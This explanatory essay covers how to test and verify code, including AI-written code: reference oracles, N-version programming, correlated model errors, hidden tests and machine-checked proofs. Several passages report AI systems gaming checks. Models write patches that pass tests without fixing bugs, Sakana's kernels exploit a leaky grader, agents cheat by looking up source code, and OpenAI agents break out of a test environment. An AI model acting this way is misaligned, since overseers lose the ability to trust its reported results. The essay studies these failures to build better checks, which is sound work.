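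He then had OpenAI's Codex repair each fault he found. After 11 repairs, neither tool found a mistranslation in about 200,000 new programs each. By the 3/n rule, the compiler's failure rate on programs of either kind was below about one in 67,000. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Lattner's criticism, since a compiler built only to pass its original tests would probably have needed far more than 11 repairs. But the random programs use only part of the C language, and Regehr has no doubt that the compiler still mishandles some of the rest.

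Differential testing has trouble when the reference is wrong. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) introduced Csmith and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers over three years. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. So when two compilers disagree on a test program that has only one correct result, at least one is wrong, but someone still has to find out which. If both make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

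That proviso matters in C because the language standard leaves the meaning of some programs undefined, so two correct compilers may produce different results for them. One of Codex's repairs went badly wrong because Regehr had given it a test program with undefined behaviour, and he had to throw the repair away.

A tester can also compare two programs without running either. Ugare and Chandra asked a model to read an AI-written patch alongside the developers' fix and predict whether the two would give the same test results. Claude Opus 4.5 was right for 93% of 200 patches when it had to trace how the code would run and cite evidence at each step. This could save a lot of computing, but even a perfect predictor would repeat the tests' mistakes. If a test requires `get_annotation`, the predictor will reject the same good patches that the test does.

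### Rebuilding a program from its finished version

Sometimes the reference program is also the specification. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a finished program and its user documentation, but not its source code, and asked them to write a new program that behaves identically. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. An agent may run the original any number of times, but it cannot read the program file or use the internet.

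Another AI agent, which could see the original source code, wrote the tests. It ran the original program on many inputs and recorded the outputs as the expected answers. The researchers discarded any test that the original program did not pass every time or that a dummy program could pass. About 249,000 tests remained, with a median of 770 per task.

This avoids most of the unfairness in SWE-bench. The tests check only outward behaviour, so they can't require a function with a particular name. They are also unlikely to require anything the agent couldn't discover, because the agent can run the same command on the original and see what happens. The audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an undocumented option.

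In May 2026, none of the nine models the researchers tried passed all the tests for any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks, though stronger models have come out since. The researchers warn that the share of tests passed does not reliably measure how much of a program works. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* criticises the original tests for repeating one another, which lets an agent earn credit several times for the same behaviour. Vetto has released a competing set of 50 tasks, so it has an interest in finding fault with the original.

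Blocking internet access turned out to be necessary. When the researchers allowed it and told the models not to cheat, a panel of nine AI judges flagged three of the four models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for those models, so the researchers preferred to block access. The task instructions printed in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) include a threat to post a cheating agent's record on an "online wall of shame", which is presumably less effective than blocking access.

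Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games often use a stricter check. They compile the rebuilt source with the compiler the game's makers used and compare the machine code with the original, byte by byte. If all the bytes match, the two games behave identically on the same machine whatever the player does, so nobody has to choose test inputs. An AI agent can run this comparison thousands of times without help. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to do such work, which had once taken volunteer teams years.

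A perfect copy of a program repeats the original's mistakes. People want this for an old game, but a company replacing its payroll program probably wants the mistakes fixed. A test that treats the old program's outputs as correct will fail the new program whenever it correctly calculates a payslip that the old one got wrong.

### Rules that connect one output to another

A tester with no source of right answers may still know how two answers should be related. For example, reversing a list doesn't change its largest number. If a program meant to find the largest number returns the last element instead, it gives 3 for [1, 2, 3] and 1 for [3, 2, 1]. The tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without working out the largest number in either list. Researchers call such a rule a *metamorphic relation*. It is particularly useful for programs such as weather simulations, where many people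 can say how the output should respond to a change in the input, even though nobody can say what the output should be.

The method misses any fault that doesn't break the rule. Adding 10 to every number in a list should raise the largest by 10, and the last-element program passes that test. A program that returns the *smallest* number satisfies both rules. Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, gives the example that swapping two numbers should not change their sum. A program that multiplied them by mistake would also pass this test. Adding rules excludes more wrong programs, but the tester rarely knows when she has enough.

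Someone also has to come up with the rules, and AI systems can now do some of this. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that reads a Python package, infers rules that its functions should obey and tests them on generated inputs. According to Anthropic, the agent looks for these rules in function names, comments, declared types and the short descriptions that programmers attach to their code. These often show what the programmer intended, which the code itself may not. But if a description is out of date, the agent may report a fault in a function that does what its users want.

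A broken rule may not matter much in practice. Keles filed more than 500 bug reports in a month while building a property-based testing tool. He began to wonder whether the faults mattered, since billions of people had used the software without running into them.

### Answers that can be checked directly

For some problems, a tester can check an output without a reference program or a second output to compare it with. The two factors of 8,051 were an example, since anyone can check them by multiplying. A less obvious example is the product of two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), for which Rūsiņš Freivalds published a checking method in 1977.

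Multiplying matrix A by matrix B means combining each row of A with each column of B. In the example below, the bottom right entry of AB is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Suppose a program returns C, which has 51 there instead.

```
A = [1 2]    B = [5 6]    AB = [19 22]    C = [19 22]
    [3 4]        [7 8]         [43 50]        [43 51]
```

The obvious check is to compute AB again, but that takes as much work as the original calculation. Freivalds' method is to pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C really is AB, the two are always equal. Working out Br first and then multiplying by A means that the tester never has to multiply two whole matrices. For 2-by-2 matrices there are only four possible choices of r:

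| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

Half the choices expose the error, and at least half always do, whatever the size of the matrices and however many entries are wrong. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The check misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. If every entry of r except the jth is held fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Dr by d, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two choices. The possible values of r therefore form pairs that differ only in the jth entry, and at least one member of each pair exposes the error.

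A single round misses a wrong answer with probability at most 1/2, so k independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/2^k. Twenty rounds bring this below one in a million. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while twenty rounds of checking take at most about 60 million.

The 3/n bound for random tests depends on where the inputs come from, but this guarantee holds for any wrong answer, even one designed to deceive the tester, as long as she picks r at random after she receives the answer. The guarantee covers only the answer she checked. The same program might multiply the next pair of matrices wrongly, so she has to run the check each time.

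Rounding also complicates the check, because computers usually store fractions approximately, and A(Br) and Cr may differ slightly even when the program is correct. The tester must therefore allow some tolerance, which can hide small errors. If the user needed BA, which generally differs from AB, the check will still accept AB. The larger limitation is that most software has no check like this; nobody knows of a quick calculation that confirms, for example, that a payroll program has treated everyone correctly.

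### Faults with no general oracle

Some rules apply to practically every program. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) calls these universal properties and contrasts them with rules specific to one program, such as that each voter may vote only once. A tool can check any program for crashes or misuse of memory without a description of what the program is for, but it can check for double voting only if someone has specified the voting rule.

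Anthropic's security researchers took up this problem in December 2026. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) covers *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, testing the models on past logic bugs and searching for new ones. The simplest methods worked best. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers found unknown flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler, Caliptra (an open design for security hardware) and eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel.

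Language models can find some faults for which nobody has written down a rule, but they have to infer the rule and may guess wrong. Suppose a model reports that an election program accepts a second ballot from the same voter. That would be a serious fault in many countries, but Estonia lets people who vote online vote again and counts only their last vote. Someone has to know which country the program is for to judge whether the report is correct.

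## What makes a test independent of the author

A tester with a reliable source of correct answers can still pass a faulty program if she overlooks the same cases as its author, or if the author can tamper with the result. The third premise rules out both by assuming that the author does not share the tester's blind spots and cannot influence the verdict.

Suppose a programmer forgets about negative numbers. His program for finding the largest number in a list starts with a best value of zero and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number, so it returns 0 for [−5, −2]. If he also writes the tests, he will probably use only positive numbers, and the program will pass. A colleague's tests might catch the mistake, but only if she thinks to try a list of negative numbers.

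A test can be independent of the author in three ways. The tester's errors may be uncorrelated with the author's, so that knowing where the author went wrong doesn't help predict where the tester will. The author may be unable to see or change the test. Or the tester may have no stake in the result because her pay and position don't depend on it, which matters most for paid auditors. A test can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a colleague who keeps her tests secret and has a guaranteed salary may still overlook the same case as the author, such as negative numbers.

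### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped that programmers who worked apart would make uncorrelated errors. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one in a million. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed.

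Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Their programs had to read simulated radar signals and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

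Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about 127 joint failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. One was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds its results. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to a poor understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, and found no ambiguity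 in the specification that would explain them. Shared teaching doesn't explain them either, since the common faults all involved programs from both universities.

Majority voting still helped a good deal. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only about one.

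### Objections, and a repeat with AI agents

Nearly all the criticism of the experiment came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the programmers had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a program with a six-page specification left little room for different designs. They also pointed to their own study of six programs, in which only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

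Knight and Leveson replied that their students' programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. The UCLA study did not test statistically whether failures were independent. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, so it probably left less room for different designs than Knight and Leveson's did.

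Knight and Leveson's best answer to their critics was a NASA study of 20 programs, which also found that failures were not independent. The study used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics had worked on it. The objection about program size is harder to dismiss. The students' programs were only a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson accepted from the start that their result might not extend to other software.

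Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents from five vendors. Working from the 1986 specification, the agents wrote 23 programs in each of three programming languages. Programs that failed the acceptance test got no second chance. The joint failures per million inputs, as Shape of Code reports them, were:

| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
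|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI-written programs failed together less often than the students' programs because they failed less often overall. But in Pascal and Rust they failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, compared with ten times for the students' programs. Switching languages seems to have made little difference. The results come from a single small problem, and there isn't much other evidence yet. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that research on AI-written code has mostly measured whether programs are correct or how different they look, neither of which shows whether they fail on the same inputs.

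### Why separate checkers miss the same faults

The students' programs failed on the same inputs even though the students did not copy from one another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this should be expected whenever some inputs are harder to handle than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same reasoning to fault-finding methods in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*.

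Let m be the chance that a checker misses a fault on a particular task. It is high for some tasks and low for others. If two checkers of the same kind work separately on one task, the chance that both miss the fault is m × m. To get the overall chance, take the average of m² across all tasks:

```
P(both miss) = mean of m²
             = (mean of m)² + variance of m
```

The second line rearranges the definition of variance, which measures how much m differs from task to task. Variance is never negative, so two checkers of the same kind cannot do better than independence would predict, and they match that prediction only if every task is equally hard.

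Suppose each checker misses 40% of faults on a quarter of the tasks and none on the rest, so each misses 10% overall. If their misses were independent, 1% of faults would get past both. But on the hard quarter, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of faults get past both, which is 4% of all faults. The formula also gives 4%, the sum of the squared mean (1%) and the variance (3%).

If the first checker misses a fault, the task must be one of the hard ones, so the second checker has a 40% chance of missing it too, rather than 10%. Adding a third checker lowers the share of faults that all of them miss to 1.6%, compared with 0.1% if their misses were independent. In the worst case, all the checkers miss the same tenth of the faults, and adding more checkers does not help.

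Checkers of different kinds can do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. The chance that two different checkers both miss a fault is the product of their mean miss rates plus the covariance of those rates across tasks, which is negative if one checker tends to do well where the other does badly. For example, if two checkers each miss 40% of faults on a different quarter of the tasks and no faults on the rest, they never miss the same fault, whereas independent checkers with the same mean miss rates would both miss 1% of faults.

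Littlewood and colleagues doubt that programmers can often achieve this by writing several versions of a program, but they find it more plausible for methods of finding faults. A random test will almost never hit a fault that depends on one exact eight-byte value, but a person reading the code may notice the comparison with that value. The same reader may miss a subtly wrong formula that the first random test would expose.

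### How similar language models' mistakes are

Using a second AI model to check the first is inexpensive and increasingly common, but the check is less useful when the two models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models agreed about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Some of the excess is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest.

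Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Using models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

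Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by performance and compared each model only with models in its band from other developers. Their measure of similarity accounts for accurate models agreeing more often because they are right more often.

These results suggest choosing a second model from a different family, but this may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 models from five families. In one comparison, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family (0 means no relationship, and 1 means the models always err together). However, pairs from different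 families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. In another comparison, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Both comparisons used classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity, so they don't directly measure what the models write.

The small gain follows from the arithmetic. If two checkers have the same miss rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). When each misses 10%, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint miss rate from about 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's miss rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to about 2%. It is therefore often better to choose a more accurate checker than one whose errors are less correlated.

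Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the error stays hidden. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

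All three studies are indirect evidence about software, because they used multiple-choice questions, CVs or short claims. A model checking code can also run it, which can help it notice a mistake it would otherwise share with the model that wrote the code.

### Tests written after the code

A tester who reads the author's code first is more likely to make the same errors. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect in five language models. They collected AI-written solutions to Python tasks from three benchmarks and kept faulty ones that passed at least half of the benchmark's own tests. The models then wrote new tests both in the same conversation as the faulty code and in a new conversation with only the task description.

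A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests that the models wrote from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests they wrote after seeing the code detected about 14%. The detection rate was lower for all five models when they had seen the code.

In a related comparison, a model given both the description and the code did hardly better than one given only the code, so it seems to have relied mostly on the code. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't solve the problem. The better tests often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others did, and they were no more numerous and covered no more lines. The other tests probably did worse because the models that had seen the code wrote down wrong expected outputs, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure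 this directly. For example, a model that has just read `return xs[-1]` might choose the revealing list [3, 1, 2] and then record 2 as the right answer.

The models were fairly small and the tasks short, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Even the better approach missed three-quarters of the faults, though the researchers had chosen faults that were hard to find.

One traditional safeguard is to watch each test fail before the code exists, which shows that the test can fail. Mark Seemann, who writes the ploeh blog, points out that programmers skip this step when they ask a model for tests of finished code. He suggests a manual form of mutation testing: breaking the code on purpose, checking that the test fails and then undoing the change. This check would not expose the test that expects 2 for [3, 1, 2], because that test fails when somebody breaks the faulty program. He also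 suggests that people write the tests and have the model write the code, which deals with this problem better, though he doubts that many programmers will want to.

### When a second model still helps

Adding a second checker usually helps, even if its errors are correlated with those of the first. In the example with the hard quarter of tasks, it reduces the missed faults from 10% to 4%, but not to the 1% that independent errors would give. Disagreements between the two checkers also show people where to look.

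A second model is likely to add more if it is accurate on its own, is given the requirement before the code, and uses a different method from the first. A team might have one model write tests from the requirement and another read the code for security flaws. Having both models read the same code to check whether it looks right would probably add less.

Extra testing may not find the faults that programs share. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest that people who write test data tend to overlook the same cases as the programmers.

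Adding more models does not help if the specification they all read is missing a requirement. Some early researchers tried to avoid this problem by using several specifications. In one experiment, programmers worked from three specifications in different languages, but one person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson describe their independence as "syntactic only". Another group had two specifications written separately and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote the program. The comparison can catch a mistake in one of them, but both writers may still have misunderstood the user.

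### Keeping the test out of the author's reach

A tester who thinks entirely differently from the author is little use if the author can change her verdict. He can do this by looking at the tests and writing a program that satisfies only those tests, or by interfering with the *grader*, the program that runs the tests and records the result.

*Hidden tests* address the first problem. The author gets the specification and perhaps a few examples, but cannot read the tests that decide the verdict. The author has to write a program that works in general, because any case might be tested. Hidden tests also make a vague specification more harmful, as the SWE-bench task that required a function called `get_annotation` showed.

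Hidden tests become less independent of the author as they are reused, because an author who learns which tests failed can gradually fit the program to them without reading them. A tester can slow this by reporting only an overall pass or fail and limiting the number of submissions, and can also keep fresh tests for the final decision.

Even if the tests are hidden, the tester needs to isolate the solution from the grader. The solution is itself a program, and if it runs with the same permissions as the grader, it may be able to read the expected answers or change the recorded result. It therefore runs in a separate environment, with no access to the grader's files or memory and no network connection that it doesn't need. The solution receives an input and returns an output, which the grader compares with the right answer outside that environment, using its own clean copy of the tests and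 its own clock.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes *kernels*, the small programs that do much of the arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana claimed that its kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Outside programmers soon tried the published kernels and found that one, supposedly 150 times faster than the standard version, was about three times slower.

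Sakana withdrew the claims and apologised. Its grader had not properly separated its own memory from that of the kernels, and in some cases it had recorded a pass without actually checking the output. The system produced kernels that benefited from these flaws without being told to, because it generated many kernels and kept those with the best scores, whether or not they were really fast. Outsiders found the problem within days because the code was public.

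### Tests that reward the wrong patch

A weak test does more damage when developers use it to train a model. In *reinforcement learning* on code, a model tries a task, and if the resulting program passes the tests, training makes the model's behaviour more likely. If the tests accept a wrong program, training reinforces the behaviour that produced it.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often this can happen. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, he asked a model to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the reported problem. The model could see the tests that decided whether the problem was fixed, along with part of the developers' fix. Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the developers' fix and counted the task as hackable if the two behaved differently on some input.

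With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the patches, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs and fell to 32.0% when the model could not see the developers' fix. These rates include some patches that may be legitimate alternatives. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report described, the rate for Sonnet 5.5 was 21.8%.

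Rajan had a model write additional tests to reject the wrong patches, then ran each test on the developers' correct patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on that patch. In a sample of these failing tests, the faults were often mundane, such as importing a file from the wrong place, but some tests required the opposite of the documented behavior. If Rajan had added these tests without checking them, a model in training would have lost its reward for correct work.

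Another model's verdicts on whether the new tests worked were not much help. Rajan could check 61 of the verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch by running the test itself, and 30 of them were wrong. In one run, the model labeled seven of the eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

Rajan recommends keeping a new test only if it passes on the correct patch and fails on the wrong one, and counting a test that crashes or never runs as a failure. In a later, larger effort, he found tests that met both conditions for 290 of 324 wrong patches that models had produced in real training data. Such a test accepts the developers' fix but may still reject a good patch that differs from it.

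The training data is also evidence that models produce such patches without being asked to cheat. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and been used to train a coding agent. On inputs that the bug report described, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix. A model reviewed these cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and most of the other differences to be harmless. No person labelled the cases, and a second model's review gave a higher figure.

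Tests that can be fooled may rarely be fooled in practice. Rajan found ways to pass 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, with wrong patches. But when he checked 1,344 passing patches from the benchmark's public leaderboard, on tasks he had not already flagged or excluded, he confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. He treats that as a minimum because his checks may have missed others.

Keeping the tests secret helped in at least one comparison. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, single attempts to fool the grader succeeded on 2 of 62 tasks, and only when the attacking model had read the grader's code. On a related set of scientific tasks, an agent with no access to the tests had an hour per task to try several kinds of attack, and failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Those graders still had gaps. When Rajan corrupted correct outputs in known ways, such as rescaling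 them, 5 of 40 accepted some results they should have rejected. The weaker ones had tolerances that were too loose or did not check every part of the output.

### How cheating could spread between agents

AI agents working in a team may copy a cheat after seeing the grader accept it from a teammate, and the habit might carry over to new tasks. A single false accept could then lead to many more, and a tester who assumed that agents misbehave independently would underestimate how often they misbehave together.

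Keeping agents from seeing one another's attempts would be safer, at least when one agent is checking another's work. The drawback is that agents working on a large program need to share what they find.

Agents may also look for information about the grader on their own. In August 2026, METR concluded that a large group of OpenAI agents who had broken out of their test environment seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

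## What a machine-checked proof adds to testing

Even with secret tests and a reliable oracle, a tester learns only about the inputs she tries. There are 2^640 possible lists of ten 64-bit integers, so she can try only a tiny share of them. A proof can cover them all, which mainly strengthens the second premise, that the check would reject a faulty solution.

### One argument for every list

The correct version of the largest-number program sets `best` to the first element, then loops through the list and replaces `best` whenever it meets a larger element. The list can be any length, so nobody can follow every possible run separately. A proof can instead use a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. One invariant that works here is that after k passes, `best` occurs in the list and none of the first k elements exceeds it. The proof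 then has three steps.

1. Before the first pass, k is 0. `best` is the first element, so it occurs in the list, and there are no earlier elements that could exceed it.
2. Suppose the invariant holds after k passes and the next element is x. If x is greater than `best`, the program sets `best` to x, which occurs in the list. The earlier elements did not exceed the old `best`, so they don't exceed x. If x is not greater than `best`, the program changes nothing, and x doesn't exceed `best` either. In both cases the invariant holds after k + 1 passes.
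3. The loop stops after one pass per element. By then the invariant covers the whole list, so the program returns a number that occurs in the list and that no other element exceeds, which is what the specification requires.

The argument does not depend on a particular length or value. It also fails for faulty programs. If the program replaced `best` on every pass, step 2 would fail, because a 1 could replace a 3. If it started from zero instead of the first element, step 1 would fail, because zero may not occur in the list.

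The exact wording of the specification can determine whether a proof succeeds. For ordinary numbers, "no element exceeds the result" and "every element is less than or equal to the result" mean the same thing. They differ for the "not a number" value that a faulty sensor can produce, because every such comparison with that value is false. With the second wording, step 2 fails until the author adds the assumption that the list contains no such value. With the first wording, the proof succeeds even though the program can still return "not a number".

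### Why an AI system can write the proof

People make mistakes in arguments like this one, and a proof about a real program needs thousands of steps. A *proof assistant*, such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is software that checks the proof instead. The user writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the software expands the proof into elementary steps. A small central program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as concluding B from A and "A implies B". The tools that help to find a proof are outside the kernel, so if one of them produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it.

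Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. This also makes the third premise easier to satisfy. A model that reviews code may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it, but the author of a program can safely write its proof as well. If the program fails to handle negative numbers, it will not get past step 1. The kernel cannot catch this error, though, if the specification also overlooks negative numbers.

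It is very hard to get an invalid proof past a checker, and Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible, but checkers do have bugs. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that the Coq proof checker had averaged one critical bug a year. One such bug affected data types with more than 255 alternatives, and in 2015 programmers used it to prove a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they could have used the bug to "prove" any program correct.

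An honest author is unlikely to hit a kernel fault like that by accident. Developers can also fix the kernel and recheck old proofs, and a second checker written by other people may reject a proof that the first one accepted. An AI agent that searches for any way to pass is a greater worry. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider the possibility that a model exploited a kernel fault. He says a tool called comparator is becoming the standard safeguard. It confirms that a finished proof establishes the original theorem using only permitted assumptions, and it runs the kernel on the proof separately.

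Faults can also lie in software whose correctness a proof assumes. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow, in which a program accesses memory beyond the space set aside for its data. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on.

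### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest application of these ideas to existing software so far. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

A proof normally requires someone to write a specification first. The two companies avoided this by using existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source software, and each participating project supplies one or more *fuzz harnesses*, which are short functions that pass arbitrary bytes from the fuzzer to the library. Claude had to prove that none of the possible inputs under 64 MB, a number with more than 150 million digits, could cause a crash.

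According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a paper critical of the project, the pipeline first compiles the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. The program includes *sanitizers*, extra checks that stop it when it misuses memory or does something the language leaves undefined. Without them, it might read the wrong part of memory and carry on. The pipeline then combines the compiled program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem automatically. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and the Rocq kernel checks it.

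The theorem requires the program to finish normally, which rules out endless loops as well as crashes. This must hold for every response that the modelled operating system can give and every arrangement of the program in memory. Some harnesses also check results. For example, a harness might compress some data, decompress it and stop with an error if the data has changed. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that decompression restores the original data, for inputs under the limit.

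When Claude finds a real fault, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new theorem about the patched program. An agent could abuse this step by rewriting the program to return immediately on every input. The scoring therefore penalises patches and rewards the agent for proving which inputs a patch affects. The project also logs and audits every patch. Users benefit from the proof only if they install the patched version.

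*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses, totalling about 180 million lines. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. The Russian technology site OpenNET gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

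### Why the proofs are about machine code

A processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from source code. If the compiler makes a mistake, a proof about the source code may not hold for the machine code. Researchers have found hundreds of compiler bugs with Csmith. A proof about the machine code applies whether or not the compiler worked correctly.

Proofs about machine code also require less modelling. A proof about source code needs a formal model of the language, and C, Rust and C++ each have complicated rules. All three compile to the same machine instructions, so one model of the processor can work for all of them. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) gives the same reasons for verifying programs for x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V processors but harder to model.

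The pipeline's automatic translation also avoids a risk of having a language model read source code and write its own formal version. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that the model may leave out an error path, in which case the proof would be about a different program from the one that runs.

The drawback of a machine-checked proof is its length. OpenNET reports that a typical program in the project has 18,000 RISC-V instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. A proof about machine code has to track which register or memory address holds the value that the source code calls `best`, and show that every read from the list stays inside the list.

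The protection against compiler faults also applies only to the program that Claude examined. Someone who compiles the same library for a laptop gets different machine code and has to trust the compiler again.

### The trusted base

Nobody has to trust Claude or read its 180 million lines. According to Lim and colleagues, the following still have to be right:

- **The harness and the theorem.** They must express what people mean by correct behaviour, because the proof establishes nothing else.
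- **The model of the processor.** If real RISC-V chips handle some instruction differently, the program may do something that the proof rules out.
- **The model of a Linux process.** It must include everything the operating system might do to the program, such as refusing a request for memory.
- **Rocq's checker.** It must not accept invalid proofs.
- **The platform that runs the checker.** This includes the compiler for OCaml, the language in which Rocq's developers wrote it, as well as the operating system and the hardware.

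Applying the theorem to the library's C code also requires assuming that the sanitizers turn every misuse of memory into a crash.

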